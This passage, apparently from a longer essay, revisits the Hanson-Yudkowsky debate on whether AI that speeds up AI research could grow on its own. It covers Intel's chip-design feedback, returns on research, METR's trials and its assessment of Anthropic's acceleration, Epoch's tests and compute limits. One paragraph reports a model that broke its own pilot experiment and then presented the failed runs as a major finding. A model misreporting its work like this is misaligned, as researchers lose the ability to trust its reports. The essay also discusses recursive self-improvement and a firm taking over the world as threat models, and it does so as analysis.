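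A commenter named Jed had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, the work of developing new ways to manufacture chips. He wrote that more computing power led to faster progress, that the relationship was probably close to linear, and that "the multiplier is not small." The slowest signal paths limit a chip's speed, and engineers find them by simulating the chip's physics. Better simulations let them leave less margin for error, but computing power usually limited how good the simulations could be. Yudkowsky had suggested in the thread using a larger number of slow processors in place of fast ones, which Intel could not easily do because few people could write software that ran well on many processors at once.

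Jed roughly estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, the same designers could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. He expected Intel to use the faster experiments to try much more radical designs. With computers from ten years in the past, he thought Intel would have to be extremely cautious, and new designs would appear much more slowly.

Jed was less sure about manufacturing. Making smaller components takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which would go no faster with more computing power. He therefore assumed, "very conservatively", that computing power had no effect on manufacturing. Since manufacturing limits how many transistors fit on a chip, Moore's Law in the strict sense would then hardly change, and the guess of 17 or 19 months could still be right. But Jed's account does overturn Yudkowsky's belief that computing power mattered little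 to the engineers. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he had had no idea that they relied so heavily on simulating the physics of their chips.

If Jed was right, the chip industry had strong feedback from its own product for decades, yet no chipmaker came close to taking over the world. Part of the reason is that chips became harder to design. Jed noted that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips grew hundreds of times more complex, so engineers needed the added computing power to keep up. This is close to the balance between speed and difficulty that Yudkowsky thought unlikely, and it supports Hanson's point that a loop can be strong without making growth accelerate. The balance may not have been a coincidence, since a company can add people and money until it reaches the pace its customers will pay for.

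Intel also sold its chips to everyone, including engineers at rival firms. Tyler said the chips helped people all over the world write software and design components that Intel then used, and he saw Intel as one part of a civilisation that was improving itself. Feedback that passes through so many other people and firms speeds up the whole industry without giving one firm a growing lead, which is again the problem of the in-house share.

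The Intel case does not refute Yudkowsky's prediction about AI. Intel's human engineers thought no faster in 2008 than in 1998, and Jed said that progress often depended on how quickly people could try out and refine new tools. But weak feedback can no longer fully explain why toolmakers fail to pull ahead of everyone else. The exchange also gives us less reason to trust Yudkowsky's verdict on Engelbart, because in the one case where an engineer checked such a verdict, Yudkowsky had greatly underestimated how much the tools mattered.

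## Whether AI that helps build AI meets the conditions

Later writers seldom cite the Engelbart post, but they kept arguing about the feedback it describes. Kaj Sotala took up the UberTool question when he summarised the debate for the 2013 book. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking an AI can do after spending its thinking on better algorithms or faster computers. He admitted that nobody understood thinking as well as Fermi had understood uranium, so nobody could calculate when the feedback would run away.

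Yudkowsky sketched what different values of k would mean. If k is well below 1, each gain in intelligence takes so much more work than the last that even millions of brilliant AIs achieve little. If k is slightly above 1, AIs gradually take over the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up, but each AI contributes only a tiny share of the progress. He attributed this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. If k is far above 1, the first AI to improve itself steadily outpaces everyone else.

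Yudkowsky also noted that about 0.6% of the neutrons from fission in Fermi's reactor emerged after a delay. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. AI research also has quick and slow returns. A better training method may help within weeks, while a new chip factory takes years. An AI that needed new chips for each round of improvement could have k above 1 and still grow only as fast as people build factories. Yudkowsky's explosion requires the quick returns alone to bring k above 1.

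By 2021 Yudkowsky had conceded that deep learning, which trains large networks on data, had advanced earlier and faster than his arguments to Hanson had suggested. He allowed that AI might gain a great deal from more computing power before it could improve itself, but he still expected foom from any AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated him that year, objected that he relied too heavily on one clean abstraction. The 2010s partly support Ngo's objection, because AI became far more capable while doing almost none of the research itself.

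Hanson argued in a 2023 post, "AI Risk, Again", that very large sudden advances are rare, as are technologies that improve many abilities at once and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. Foom needs all three together. He had made much the same objection to UberTool, and it rests on how often such things have happened before.

### How much of the work AI speeds up

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

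Those tools are now out of date. METR (2026) collected new data with newer tools and thought programmers were probably working faster, but could no longer measure the effect well. Many programmers did not want to do tasks without AI, so they stayed out of the study or held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

The older trial is still a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, including AI researchers' impressions. In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

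Anthropic also counted the code its contributors merged, and found that in the second quarter of 2026 they merged eight times as much per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. This need not mean eight times as much research. If coding were half the work and AI made it eight times as fast, the research would go 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the research would go only twice as fast. And some of the extra code may be longer than it needs to be, or do things nobody would have bothered to program by hand.

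But AI now does more than the coding half. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in choosing what to aim for. A text editor could neither carry out an experiment nor choose its aim. The hidden labour has therefore shrunk a good deal since Engelbart's time and is now mostly judgement.

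Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested how much judgement the models lack by giving them its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. A researcher would have to find the mistake and repeat the experiment.

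Newer models did not remove the difficulty. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. However, Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try. Work that falls short of the employee standard may also help employees a lot, so a failed task doesn't mean AI saved no time.

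### Anthropic's faster progress

The most direct evidence on research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

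Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would account for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, making the pace about 1.7 times the old one.

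Readers have to take some of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it did so to avoid helping other developers. In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low.

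Doubling the pace of AI progress may require a much larger increase in researchers' labour. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, worked backwards from METR's estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten times to account for good ideas becoming harder to find since the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

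That would be an enormous change from Engelbart's laboratory, but Cotra derived the figure of ten from METR's figure of two, so it is not additional evidence that AI caused the acceleration. The staff reports don't depend on METR's figure, but METR's trial shows that such reports can be very inaccurate.

A rival explanation is a new training method. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024. That year OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic showed no such jump in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. If the same training method caused both jumps, Anthropic just adopted it on a large scale later, and AI's help with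 research may explain much less than 80%.

METR thought that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025, and it based its 80% on Anthropic's current pace. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can be fairly confident that Anthropic sped up but much less confident about why.

### Whether the gains feed themselves

A laboratory whose tools doubled its pace only once would be like Yudkowsky's friend with his single bond. For k to stay above 1, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

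Suppose AI does all the research, and making it twice as good doubles the research it does in a month. Progress then speeds up only if each doubling in quality takes less than twice as much research as the last. Economists use *r* for the number of times the software's quality doubles each time the total research put into it doubles. Each doubling in quality then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so progress speeds up only if *r* is greater than 1.

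In 2024, Epoch estimated r from the history of several kinds of software. It got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, where it had unusually good data, and higher but very uncertain figures elsewhere. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.

The outcomes differ greatly across this range. If the first doubling takes three months, then at r = 0.4 the second takes eight and a half months and the third two years, so the process is soon too slow to matter. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 89% as long as the last, and the tenth still takes a month. At r = 3.6, each takes about 61% as long, and any number of doublings would fit into eight months, though real software would reach some limit first. Davidson and Houlden thought it about 60% likely that such a process would compress more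 than three years of progress into one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten.

These estimates come from years when people did nearly all the research, and they cover a few kinds of software for which records exist, so they do not show that r is above 1 for AI. But they do count against Yudkowsky's claim that returns must fall within a narrow range, his "keyhole", for takeoff to be gradual, since progress speeds up quite gently at r = 1.2.

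METR's assessment gives more recent but less exact evidence. As Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises it, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

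According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's scores rose in a roughly straight line before the jump and in a steeper straight line after it, which looks more like a single gain than like feedback. But on Cotra's account, feedback can be growing even when the line is straight. Anthropic's staff is growing no faster than before, and each new idea takes more work to find, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. A second jump that wasn't caused by a new training method would be good evidence for her view, but another year at the same pace would not settle the question.

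In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Such a large change after one heavily redacted report suggests that people outside the laboratories have little evidence to go on.

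### What a laboratory still needs from outside

The example in which AI does all the research leaves out the computers it needs to test its ideas. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the recent growth in what models can do came from better algorithms rather than more computing power. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers find better algorithms by trying many of them, and each trial uses computing power.

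Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling the labour makes progress 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour. This also raises the threshold for self-feeding growth. Each doubling of the AI's ability must now take less than 1.46 times as much research as the last, rather than less than twice as much, so r must be above about 1.8. An r of 1.2 estimated without accounting for this would be too low.

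If labour and computing power both double, the pace doubles too, and labour accounts for only about 55% of the increase. Tadepalli argued that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that this brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but experiments are a separate use. On Tadepalli's account, AI is still important because it makes the extra computing power worth buying, but part of the speed-up depends on chips that someone else has to make.

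Greenblatt's formula may even overstate how much extra labour helps. It implies that enough researchers can always make up for a shortage of chips, so that a thousand times the labour would make progress about 45 times as fast on the same computers. If some experiments have to be large and can't run any faster, they limit the speed of progress no matter how well researchers plan. On the other hand, better researchers may learn more from each experiment or find experiments that need less compute. Nobody has tested the formula with anything close to a thousandfold increase in labour.

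Tom Reed (2026) thinks an isolated laboratory would also run out of problems to practise on. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, he accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that general superintelligence would soon follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise. Programmers have left a vast record of their work online, but for most jobs there is only writing about the work. He compares training a model on such writing to teaching a machine chess from commentary instead of games.

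Reed doubts that AI researchers could simulate the missing practice, because they couldn't tell whether their simulation was accurate without checking it against the world. His example is that human maintainers would reject almost half of the programming solutions that automatic graders accept. He also thinks some information doesn't exist until people act, such as what customers will choose when offered a new product. He thinks designing an AI that learns quickly on the job wouldn't avoid the difficulty, because its designers would need to test it on a wide range of real problems.

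This argument works well for running a company or designing drones for a war, but less well for AI research, where a laboratory can train a model and check whether the new method beat the old one. An AI could therefore speed up AI research a great deal while remaining mediocre at much else, and METR's evidence from well-specified tasks is compatible with that. But choosing which experiments matter is also hard to grade automatically, and Epoch found the models weak at it.

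In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. Their argument is more about the wider economy than AI labs, so it doesn't rule out k above 1 in AI research. But it is relevant to Hanson's question about taking over the world, because a company that improves its models very quickly may still have to wait for hospitals, factories and governments to use them.

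If Reed is right, UberTool's plan to keep its improvements to itself until it was ready to win would fail, because its AI could not learn without customers. But the leading AI companies already have many customers, and selling access to a model does not reveal how they trained it. They can learn from the outside world while keeping their best methods and newest models to themselves.
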